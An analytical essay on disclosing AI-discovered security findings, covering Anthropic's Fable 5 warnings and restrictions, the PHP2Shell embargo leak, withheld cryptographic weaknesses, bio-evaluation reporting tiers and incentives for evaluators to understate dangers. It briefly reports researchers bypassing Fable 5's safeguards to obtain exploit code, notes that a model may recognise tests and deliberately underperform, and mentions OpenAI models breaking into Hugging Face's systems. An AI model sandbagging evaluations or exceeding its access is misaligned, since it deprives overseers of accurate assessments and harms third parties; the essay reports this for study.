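It is harder to tell how much Anthropic itself gained from the warning. Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced once their free credits ran out, so the project also gave some of the world's largest companies a trial of Anthropic's most expensive product. Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). By July, Fortune (2026) put the company's private valuation at about $1 trillion. But customers also wanted the new models for ordinary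 work. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had finished a rewrite of its code in a day, when a team would have needed more than two months. That demand would have led to strong sales even without a warning about hacking.

The precautions also caused problems for Anthropic. Many users complained that Fable 5 blocked harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse carried "real costs". The largest known disruption came on June 12, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

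The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

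Anthropic's warning to officials in April that the model's abilities mattered to national security may have contributed to this, because it gave them reason to take even a narrow bypass seriously. They might have left a similar report about a model without that reputation to the company. If so, disclosure caused a commercial loss, but the government also believed the warning and acted on it.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

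Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reported more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws found so far. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

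It did give figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Serious open-source flaws, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that people had not checked. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6 per cent.

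These figures are low partly because they are early, as a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and partly because some patches go unannounced. But there was also a shortage of people to make the repairs. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws. At that stage, the shortage of people limited repairs more than access to the most capable model did.

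The inducement effect of publishing is only what the public announcement added. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7. They needed the model and an explanation of what it could do, and Anthropic could have given them both in private, so not every repair should be counted as a harm that the warning prevented.

The public announcement probably had some effect of its own. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their own code with publicly available models, which an unknown project could not have done. The announcement may also have helped to persuade governments. On June 2, the White House issued an executive order on AI and security that set up a clearing house for software flaws, and Anthropic says it worked closely with officials on the approach behind the order. Christiano hoped for this kind of response when he argued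 for publishing test results. However, Anthropic had been talking to officials privately before the announcement, so here too we can't separate the effect of the public warning from that of the private one.

### Why later attacks could not settle the question

Anthropic warned in June that once other companies released similar models without safeguards, attacks could become much more frequent and less predictable. Epoch AI noted that some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its release led to no catastrophe. This is weak evidence against the warning, because GPT-5.5 was worse at developing exploits than the version of Mythos Preview the partners received, and a rise in attacks could take months to appear.

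A rise in AI-assisted attacks would not prove much about the warning either. If a security agency counted twice as many in the autumn of 2026 as in the spring, many of them might come from people trying known weaknesses on thousands of poorly maintained networks, which doesn't require a model like Mythos.

The announcement could have encouraged some of these attacks by showing criminals what AI can do for them. But attackers' tools might have become cheaper and better over those months without Anthropic's publicity. Fable 5 would have been on sale since the summer, so even linking the attacks to Anthropic's models would not show that its warning had encouraged them. Security teams might also have been looking harder for AI-assisted attacks, which would increase the number they reported.

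If the attacks did little damage, that would be just as hard to explain. Partners might have closed the worst holes in time, which would mean the warning, or at least the access that came with it, helped prevent the damage. Criminals might also have lacked models good enough to exploit those holes, or not bothered because older holes still worked. Under all three explanations, the attacks would be numerous and unsophisticated.

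Researchers also have no unwarned group for comparison. They could compare the number of break-ins between April and June at organisations that received Mythos Preview in April with the number at similar organisations that waited until June. But both groups had read the same announcement, so this would measure the value of having the model rather than the effect of the warning.

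## Findings told first to those who can act

Publishing a finding warns defenders and attackers at the same time. Selective disclosure tries to give defenders a head start by sharing the finding, or its details, only with people chosen because they can act on it. Project Glasswing was one such attempt. The approach works best when a few people can repair the problem before anyone else learns of it. Software flaws often come close to meeting that condition, weaknesses in cryptography less so, and biological hazards hardly at all.

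### Ten weeks of secrecy about PHP

By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request uses.

In 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer repairing a problem found in an outside audit noticed the first signs of a flaw in what PHP does when it runs out of memory. Nobody could find a practical way to attack it. Every possible fix risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash websites or forcing the makers of many add-ons to change their code. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree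 on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which funds PHP's development, calls the delay "a structural failure".

The people best placed to fix the fault therefore knew about it for more than a year and a half without fixing it. They acted once someone proved it was dangerous. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models, and the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under it on July 30, 2026. On August 11, Calif reported a working attack based on the 2024 fault. OpenAI independently reported the same fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported more ways to attack it on August 24. The fix became the foundation's top priority, and its staff eventually worked on it around the clock.

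Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the companies involved kept quiet because the latest AI models can write exploits for new flaws so quickly. If they had warned the public in August, website operators would have had to choose for ten weeks between staying exposed and shutting down. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected some stopgap settings that people were recommending just before the release, along with a PHP core developer's reply that only updating would be enough.

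But secrecy doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who finds the flaw independently. Three teams with modern tools had reported the danger within two weeks of each other, so a hostile team might have found it too. It was not easy to find, though. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and in its account it doesn't credit that scan with finding the attack.

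### How the secret got out

The foundation planned to publish on October 22. At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the two flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation believes they helped others develop exploits, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

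Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who broke the embargo (the agreement to stay silent until a set date) was a forum user who did not know it existed. Such mistakes are easy to make. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (August 2026) warns that GitHub's private security reports have no field for an embargo date. The maintainer and the person reporting the flaw have to agree on a date themselves, and anyone who hears about the flaw second-hand may never learn of the date.

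The foundation brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish at once because it was still packaging the fix. Early on October 21, the software distributor Chainguard released versions that contained the fix. Like other distributors, Chainguard had received it in advance so that its users could update as soon as the news was public. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports are unconvincing.

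Even if Lorenc misjudged the reports, his reasoning shows why an embargo tends to collapse once it begins to leak. A distributor that thinks attacks have started can protect its own customers by releasing the fix early, while most of the added risk falls on other people's customers. A depositor who expects a bank run has a similar reason to withdraw first.

Telling more distributors lets more users update on the day of public disclosure, but makes an earlier leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients, 39 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200.

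Someone may have known about the flaws even before the leak. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use them on October 17. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. If an insider talked, the foundation or its partners had told too many people. If the attacker found the flaws independently, the secrecy was already failing, and a faster release would have helped more than telling fewer people.

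### What attacks followed

The leak drew some attackers, but publication drew far more. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request to that security firm's decoys to about seven hours after the leak and 16 hours before the fix. Cloudflare saw this pattern:

| Period | Attempts Cloudflare saw |
|---|---|
| 10 hours before publication | Thousands |
| First 45 minutes after publication | Tens of thousands |
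| First two hours | Hundreds of thousands |
| By late that evening | Millions |

These figures measure attackers' interest, not damage. The foundation examined several of the exploits shared on the evening of the leak and found none that worked. A day after the release, Riley knew of no confirmed break-in. The security company Defiant had seen none among the more than 5 million WordPress sites it protects.

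The precautions caused disruption. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, Greig reports. According to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access.

Successful attacks came to light over the following week. By October 29, the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that used PHP2Shell to run commands on firewalls and then a separate Linux flaw to take full control of them. Jones's *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the campaign used AI and hit about two dozen targets, some linked to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation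 Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a breach at a European government body, where attackers reached password data and showed signs of using AI agents.

The known attacks were few but serious, and the worst were on firewalls rather than ordinary websites. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported no known compromised WordPress sites as of October 30. The attackers had built a version of the exploit for Palo Alto's firewalls. A firewall's owner may not know that it contains PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it was in place.

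Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show that it did, because shutdowns and quick updates may have prevented others.

### The gap between leak and repair

The harm a leak can do depends on how many vulnerable machines are online while attackers have a working method. Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerable servers, and attackers need 12 hours to turn a leak or an announcement into an attack. Once the fix is out, the number of vulnerable servers halves every two days. Each hour that one vulnerable server is online while a working attack is in circulation counts as one server-hour of exposure.

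| When the secret gets out | Exposure before the fix | Exposure after the fix | Total server-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fix, as planned | 0 | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| 23 hours before the fix | 11,000 | 69,000 | 80,000 |
| 30 days before the fix | 708,000 | 69,000 | 777,000 |

PHP's fix came about 23 hours after the leak. In the example, a leak that late adds a little over a third to the exposure, while a leak a month before the fix multiplies it by 13. PHP's leak did much less harm than it would have in September because the fix was nearly ready.

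Most of the exposure in the 23-hour case comes after the fix, when secrecy no longer helps. If operators updated twice as fast, so that the number of unrepaired servers halved every day, exposure would fall by about 35,000 server-hours, compared with 22,000 if the leak were prevented. Amazon reached a similar conclusion from its decoys, arguing that organisations should measure patching times in hours because attackers now act too quickly for the usual 7- or 30-day limits.

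Some machines will never get the fix. The PHP project repaired only versions 8.2 and later, and Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may not receive a patch. If half the servers in the example stay unpatched, they alone add about 4.4 million server-hours of exposure in the first year, and even a perfectly kept embargo would not have helped their owners. However, the lack of WordPress break-ins suggests that many exposed machines are hard to attack in practice, so exposure overstates the damage.

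### Cryptographic weaknesses without names

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

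A remedy already existed. The American standards agency, NIST, had published post-quantum standards, designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The companies say the new findings don't affect these standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

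Three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had announced the discoveries on December 2 without naming the companies, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They may be compatible, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them later if it finds a method. That matters a great deal for military secrets that must be kept for 30 years, but very little for most online shopping.

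The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat.

Going public before the repair makes more sense here than it would have with PHP. A small team could write PHP's fix in secret, but too many organisations have to replace their own cryptography for anyone to tell them all privately. They can also begin without knowing which algorithm is weak, because the replacements are already available. The missing details still make it harder for an organisation that can't replace everything at once to decide where to start.

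### What the announcement gave away

Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the joint statement strongly suggests cryptography is not about to collapse. The companies' schedules support that reading, since a company that expected attacks within weeks would be unlikely to give itself until mid-2027. But bringing a large migration forward by years is expensive, so the companies presumably take the danger seriously.

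A hostile reader learns from the announcement that there is something to find and that AI models can help find it. Suppose an intelligence agency would value a break at $1 billion, and a search costs $50 million. If the agency puts the chance of success at 2 per cent, its expected gain is $20 million, which is less than the search costs. The search becomes worthwhile if the announcement raises that estimate to 20 per cent, because the expected gain is then $200 million.

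The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is probably true of a well-funded agency that was already searching, but the announcement matters more to those who had thought searching was hopeless.

Readers can also narrow down where to look. The post-quantum standards mainly replace older public-key methods, which let computers set up a shared secret key or prove who sent a message, so a reader would suspect those methods first. The companies ruled out the new standards and said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, a branch of mathematics that some of those standards use. The Financial Times then reported, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), that the findings do not break RSA-2048,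 a standard used in online finance. Each reassurance helps the users of one system but also shortens the list of systems attackers need to examine, and enough of them would identify the vulnerable one.

Leaving a long list of possibly affected systems also harms people whose systems may be sound. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect that mathematics. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, Bloomingbit reported. After the joint statement, it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

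If investors saw a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would halve Bitcoin's value, its price should fall by 5 per cent, even if none of them believed it was broken. If the weaknesses turn out not to affect Bitcoin, anyone who sold at the lower price will have lost money because the warning was vague. Sound banks face a similar problem when depositors know that some bank is weak but not which one.

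### Reporting tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rules on who should learn what from biological tests of AI models. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws on discussions among experts and its member AI developers. It warns of information hazards, which come from the details themselves, and attention hazards, which arise when a report makes people aware of a kind of misuse they might not have considered.

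| Audience | What it should usually receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general field, outline of the methods, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, how the evaluators analysed the results, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques used to strengthen the model |
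| Those responsible for the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

A threat model here is a full account of who might cause what harm and how. Trusted networks can include government agencies, researchers, important suppliers and other AI developers. The most restricted audience is typically the model's developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies.

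The public tier contains what outsiders need to judge a study without learning how to misuse a model. For example, if an evaluator reports that a model helped people plan laboratory work, readers need to know whether those people were students or experienced biologists. That detail is of little use to an attacker. The Forum also wants evaluators to publish one sample question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

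The hardest items to place were the techniques evaluators use to strengthen a model before testing it, such as extra training or additional tools. Many experts wanted evaluators to publish these, but not enough agreed to put them in the public tier. An attacker could copy the techniques, but if they are withheld, an outsider can't tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the evaluator didn't try hard enough. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the amount of effort, such as the hours spent.

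Sharing these techniques with trusted networks may keep them from terrorists, but not from competitors, because other AI developers belong to those networks. In a close race, a technique that makes a model much better at biology could help a rival catch up.

The tiers also depend on the results. A headline finding is usually public, but the Forum would keep it private if it confirmed a specific new biological threat. The Forum recommends naming any model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help deal with the problem, but it also advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who finds such a weakness in a public model can't follow both recommendations, though the Forum describes its guidelines as general rather than absolute.

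### A hazard without a patch

The Forum would allow wider sharing of details about a specific weakness in a model once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. This is roughly how an embargo on a software flaw works. If the weakness is a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can close it, and the deadline discourages delay. This approach only works while the developer controls the model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

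If a test reveals a better way to cause an outbreak, that information stays dangerous even after the model is patched to refuse to repeat it. Vaccines, better detection and closer checks on laboratory orders could reduce the danger, but they take years and may never remove it. In the server example, this would be a fix that never arrives, so exposure would keep growing for as long as attackers had the method. A 12-month limit is therefore reasonable for a loophole in a model, but not for the dangerous information someone could get through it.

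Secrets are also much harder to keep over the long term. If a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each month, it has a 98 per cent chance of lasting the ten weeks that PHP needed, but only a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Evaluators who withhold a biological finding mostly gain time, which is of little use unless someone who can strengthen defences knows what to prepare for. That is a good reason to tell public health and security agencies early, even though each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak.

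### What outsiders can check

Keeping the PHP flaws secret delayed outside checking by about ten weeks. After the release, anyone could read the corrected code and test the flaws. The foundation already had good evidence before then, because Calif and OpenAI had independently reported the same fault, though both worked under OpenAI's programme.

The cryptographic findings are harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI "separately found weaknesses", but they did not say they had found the same ones, so neither company may have confirmed the other's result. Britain's agency provides some confirmation, but the public can't see what it examined. Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell how long they and the government waited before warning everyone else. They have also given no date for publishing the details.

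The companies could have allowed a later check at little risk by publishing hashes of the findings, as Anthropic did for software flaws it withheld in April, but the December statement contains none. They could also ask a few independent cryptographers to examine the mathematics in confidence. Checking a method is usually much easier than discovering it, so a small group might be enough.

In biology, outsiders may never see the most important parts of an evaluation. They can rerun a public benchmark, but they can't examine the full threat model or repeat a private test. Members of a trusted network can do more, although developers may have a large say in who belongs to it. The Forum notes that some experts want greater openness when an evaluator says a model lacks a dangerous ability, since that report should be less useful to an attacker. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators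 may publish little more than an overall risk level, so outsiders would have less evidence for alarming findings than for reassuring ones.

This rule could also reveal the information it is meant to protect. Suppose 10 of 100 evaluations find a dangerous ability and all 10 are reported briefly, while 10 of the other 90 are reported briefly for commercial reasons. A reader who sees a brief report can infer a 50 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, up from 10 per cent. Evaluators could prevent this by publishing the same amount of detail whatever they found. But if they made every report brief, outsiders would lose the evidence they need to check claims that a model is safe.

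## When evaluators of AI models will understate what they find

Evaluators who withhold hazardous details for good reasons can also understate a danger without outsiders noticing. Evaluators understate a finding when they describe it as smaller, or report it later or more vaguely, than their evidence warrants. Like auditors, evaluators weigh the harm of missing a danger against the harm of a false alarm, but they also have to consider the harm that publishing a correct finding can do.

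### A rule with three costs

Let p be the chance, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. M is what the evaluator expects to lose if it plays down a real danger, and F is what it expects to lose from a false alarm. D is what it expects to lose from the disclosure itself, whether or not the finding is right. D might include lost customers, a rival catching up, or blame for an attack that used a published method.

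A full report then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F + D, and an understated one has an expected cost of pM. The two are equal when

p = (F + D) / (M + F)

and the evaluator does better to report in full whenever p is above that. If D is zero, this is the auditor's two-cost rule. If D is larger than M, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so the evaluator will understate even a danger it is certain of.

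M is probably smaller for evaluators than for auditors. Anyone can look up who signed a bankrupt company's last clean audit report, but if someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, investigators may never find out which model helped, let alone who tested it.

The developer's own evaluation team works for the company that loses sales when a false alarm delays a release. If the team misses a danger, most of the harm falls on the victims of an attack, though the company may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A harmful disclosure can lose the company customers or its lead, while the public suffers from what attackers and careless rivals do with the information. Individual employees who delay a launch may also lose a bonus or their job.

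An outside evaluator has no sales to lose, but a developer that loses sales over a report can refuse the evaluator access to its next model, whether the report was accurate or a false alarm. An evaluator that misses a danger may lose its reputation for rigour, which is the main thing it has to offer.

A government institute has more reason to worry about missing a danger, because ministers and the public will ask why it gave no warning. But a false alarm could damage its relations with an industry that the government wants to promote and whose cooperation the institute may need. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that American security agencies can get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but only if developers agree. The order gives the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch. If the institute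 leaks a finding, the leak harms the developer and the public, and developers may stop volunteering their models.

Suppose tests suggest that an unreleased model could help an amateur break into water companies' control systems, and the evidence supports a 40 per cent chance that the danger is real. All three evaluators have the same results. The costs below are invented and are in millions of dollars, or harm the evaluator would consider equally bad.

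| | False alarm (F) | Missed danger (M) | Disclosure (D) | Threshold | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 20 | 100 | 40 | 50% | Understated |
| Outside evaluator | 1 | 4 | 2 | 60% | Understated |
| Government institute | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 25% | Full |

The outside evaluator has far less money at stake than the developer but is more reluctant to report the finding in full, because losing access would hurt it half as much as missing a danger. If its contract guaranteed access for several years, D might fall to 0.5 and its threshold to 30 per cent, and it would report the finding in full. If the institute feared that developers would stop volunteering their models, its D might rise to 2 and its threshold to 50 per cent, and it would then understate the finding too.

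### Three reasons for a low report

An evaluator may report less danger than there is because it believes publicity would do harm, because a full report would hurt its own interests, or because its tests were too weak to find the danger. The rule gives the same threshold whether D is the evaluator's concern for strangers or its own lost income, so we can't infer the motive from a single report. Comparing what the evaluator tells different audiences helps identify the motive.

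If the developer with a D of 40 fears only that rivals and attackers would use the information, a confidential report to the government might cut D to 4. The threshold would fall to 24/120, or 20 per cent, and the developer would tell officials everything. But if the 40 is the sales it would lose to government restrictions on the model, confidentiality does not reduce D, and the developer will understate the danger to officials as well. The US government's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the risk of restrictions is real.

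| Cause of the low report | Report to government | Public report | Evaluator's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that publicity does harm | Full | Thin | Match the report to government |
| Private cost | Thin | Thin | More alarming than either report |
| Weak testing | Too low | Too low | Just as low |

Better tests should eliminate only the errors caused by weak testing. They would give an evaluator with either motive for understating findings more to leave out.

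The table doesn't cover the case where a finding hurts the company only if it becomes public. A company that worries about how customers will react, but not regulators, will also report fully to the government and thinly to the public. What it leaves out of the public report may then reveal its motive. Attackers can use a description of an attack method, but they gain little from knowing whether the model's safeguards were on during a test. A company that leaves out facts of the second kind is probably not doing so to protect the public.

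People may also sincerely believe that publicity is harmful partly because the belief is convenient. The auditors who expected their opinions to be self-fulfilling may have believed that partly for the same reason.

### How weak tests hide a danger

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an honest evaluator. It places dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10 and orders the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The evaluator reports the highest level at which any test finds something. The paper assumes that a test aimed above the AI model's true level never finds anything, so every error makes the AI model look safer than it is.

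Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, which is higher where the evaluator has more or better tests. To find the chance of missing a model that has crossed a danger threshold, add up the sensitivity from the threshold to the model's true level and call the total R. Then

P(missed) = e^(−R)

where e is the usual mathematical constant. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 and compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per level.

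If the model has reached level 10, the weaker tests can detect the crossing over five levels, so R is 2.5 and the chance of missing it is about 8 per cent. Suppose the evaluator can't afford to develop tests for severe dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. R is then 0.9, with 0.5 from the first level above the threshold and 0.4 from the other four combined, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 41 per cent.

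| Model's true level | Chance of noticing it has passed level 5: strong tests | Weak tests | Weak tests, thin above level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 39% | 39% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 92% | 59% |

An evaluator with the weaker tests would also report a danger about two levels too low on average, even if it published everything it knew. An evaluator that puts all its effort into the most severe dangers can still miss less severe ones. If its tests have a sensitivity of 0.1 up to level 6 and a high sensitivity only above that, it has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing that a model at level 6 has crossed the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests for severe dangers and tests close to what current models can do.

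They could not estimate these sensitivities for real evaluations, so the percentages are only illustrations. Real tests can also give exaggerated results, as they did in Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings.

But shortage of time is a real problem. Bova and colleagues note that METR tested OpenAI's o1 model with far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for. METR said it expected its results to be too low for this reason, so it did not understate what it found, but anyone who quoted the scores without that caveat would have understated it.

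A developer also chooses how much testing to pay for. Bova and colleagues describe how competition can shorten the time for tests, and how staff with a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then look for evidence to justify the dismissal. Such a company could truthfully say it had found no danger. One way to tell whether it lacked the resources for better testing or preferred not to know is to offer it that testing for free. It should accept if it only lacked the resources, but might find reasons to refuse if it preferred not to know.

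Better tests may not help if the model recognises them and deliberately does badly. Running more tests like them would then make the false result look more reliable.

### What company reports left out

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, March 2025) reviewed what leading developers had published about their models. Pre-mitigation evaluations test a version of the model without safeguards, ideally one that answers every request it can, while post-mitigation evaluations test the version with safeguards that customers use.

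Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions about making a weapon when tested without safeguards, but refuses 75 of those 80 when tested with them. A report of only the test with safeguards would give a score of 5, the same as for a model that could answer almost none of the questions without safeguards. The difference matters if someone jailbreaks or steals the model, because it can still answer all 80. A report of only the test without safeguards would not show whether the safeguards worked.

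Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both:

| Developer | What it had published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (o1) | Results with and without safeguards, with scores and methods |
| Anthropic (Claude 3 and 3.5) | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds, but no results with safeguards |
| Google (Gemini 1.5) | Dangerous capability results with safeguards only |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | One sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without stating which version it tested |
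| Alibaba (Qwen) | A brief test of how the finished model handled some harmful requests |
| DeepSeek (V3) | No safety evaluation |

Google wrote that Gemini refused requests more often than earlier models, but Google gave no refusal rate. At the time, Google let customers retrain the model on their own data without restrictions, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Test results without safeguards would therefore have been especially useful. Meta published Llama's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone could retrain it too. Meta's cybersecurity tests were supposedly "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests, which suggests some safeguards remained.

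Fear of helping attackers doesn't explain most of these gaps. An attacker would learn little from a refusal rate or from a statement of which version Meta tested, and OpenAI's report on o1 shows that a company could publish both sets of results. It is more plausible that disclosure would have hurt the developers' own interests, or that their testing was weak. A developer has to build a version without safeguards before it can test one, and the industry had no agreed definition of such a version. Independent evaluators couldn't supply the missing results, since METR and Britain's AI Security Institute had mostly tested models with their safeguards on.

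The review covered only public documents, so it doesn't show whether the companies told governments much more. We would expect them to have done so if they were worried about publicity. The documents are also old by AI standards, so the review is evidence of how companies behaved when disclosure was voluntary, not of what they publish now.

Some reports in 2025 came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published a model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

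Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were already in public use, so rivals could measure their capabilities without waiting for a model card. It is hard to see how delaying the cards protected anyone. The companies may have acted out of self-interest, wanting to launch quickly and deal with awkward questions later, but the delays could also mean that testing was unfinished at launch. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than earlier models, but readers had to take the company's word for that, and a short report could have given them the evidence.

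### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

News came out on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

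OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It did not give details or link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

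The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she heard that she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three deny having leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

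In that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell the company's safety oversight bodies that its handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Forlini reports that they also worry OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

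None of this shows that OpenAI suppressed a finding. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, about a month before the dismissals became public. How the dismissals affect the people who still work at OpenAI matters more.

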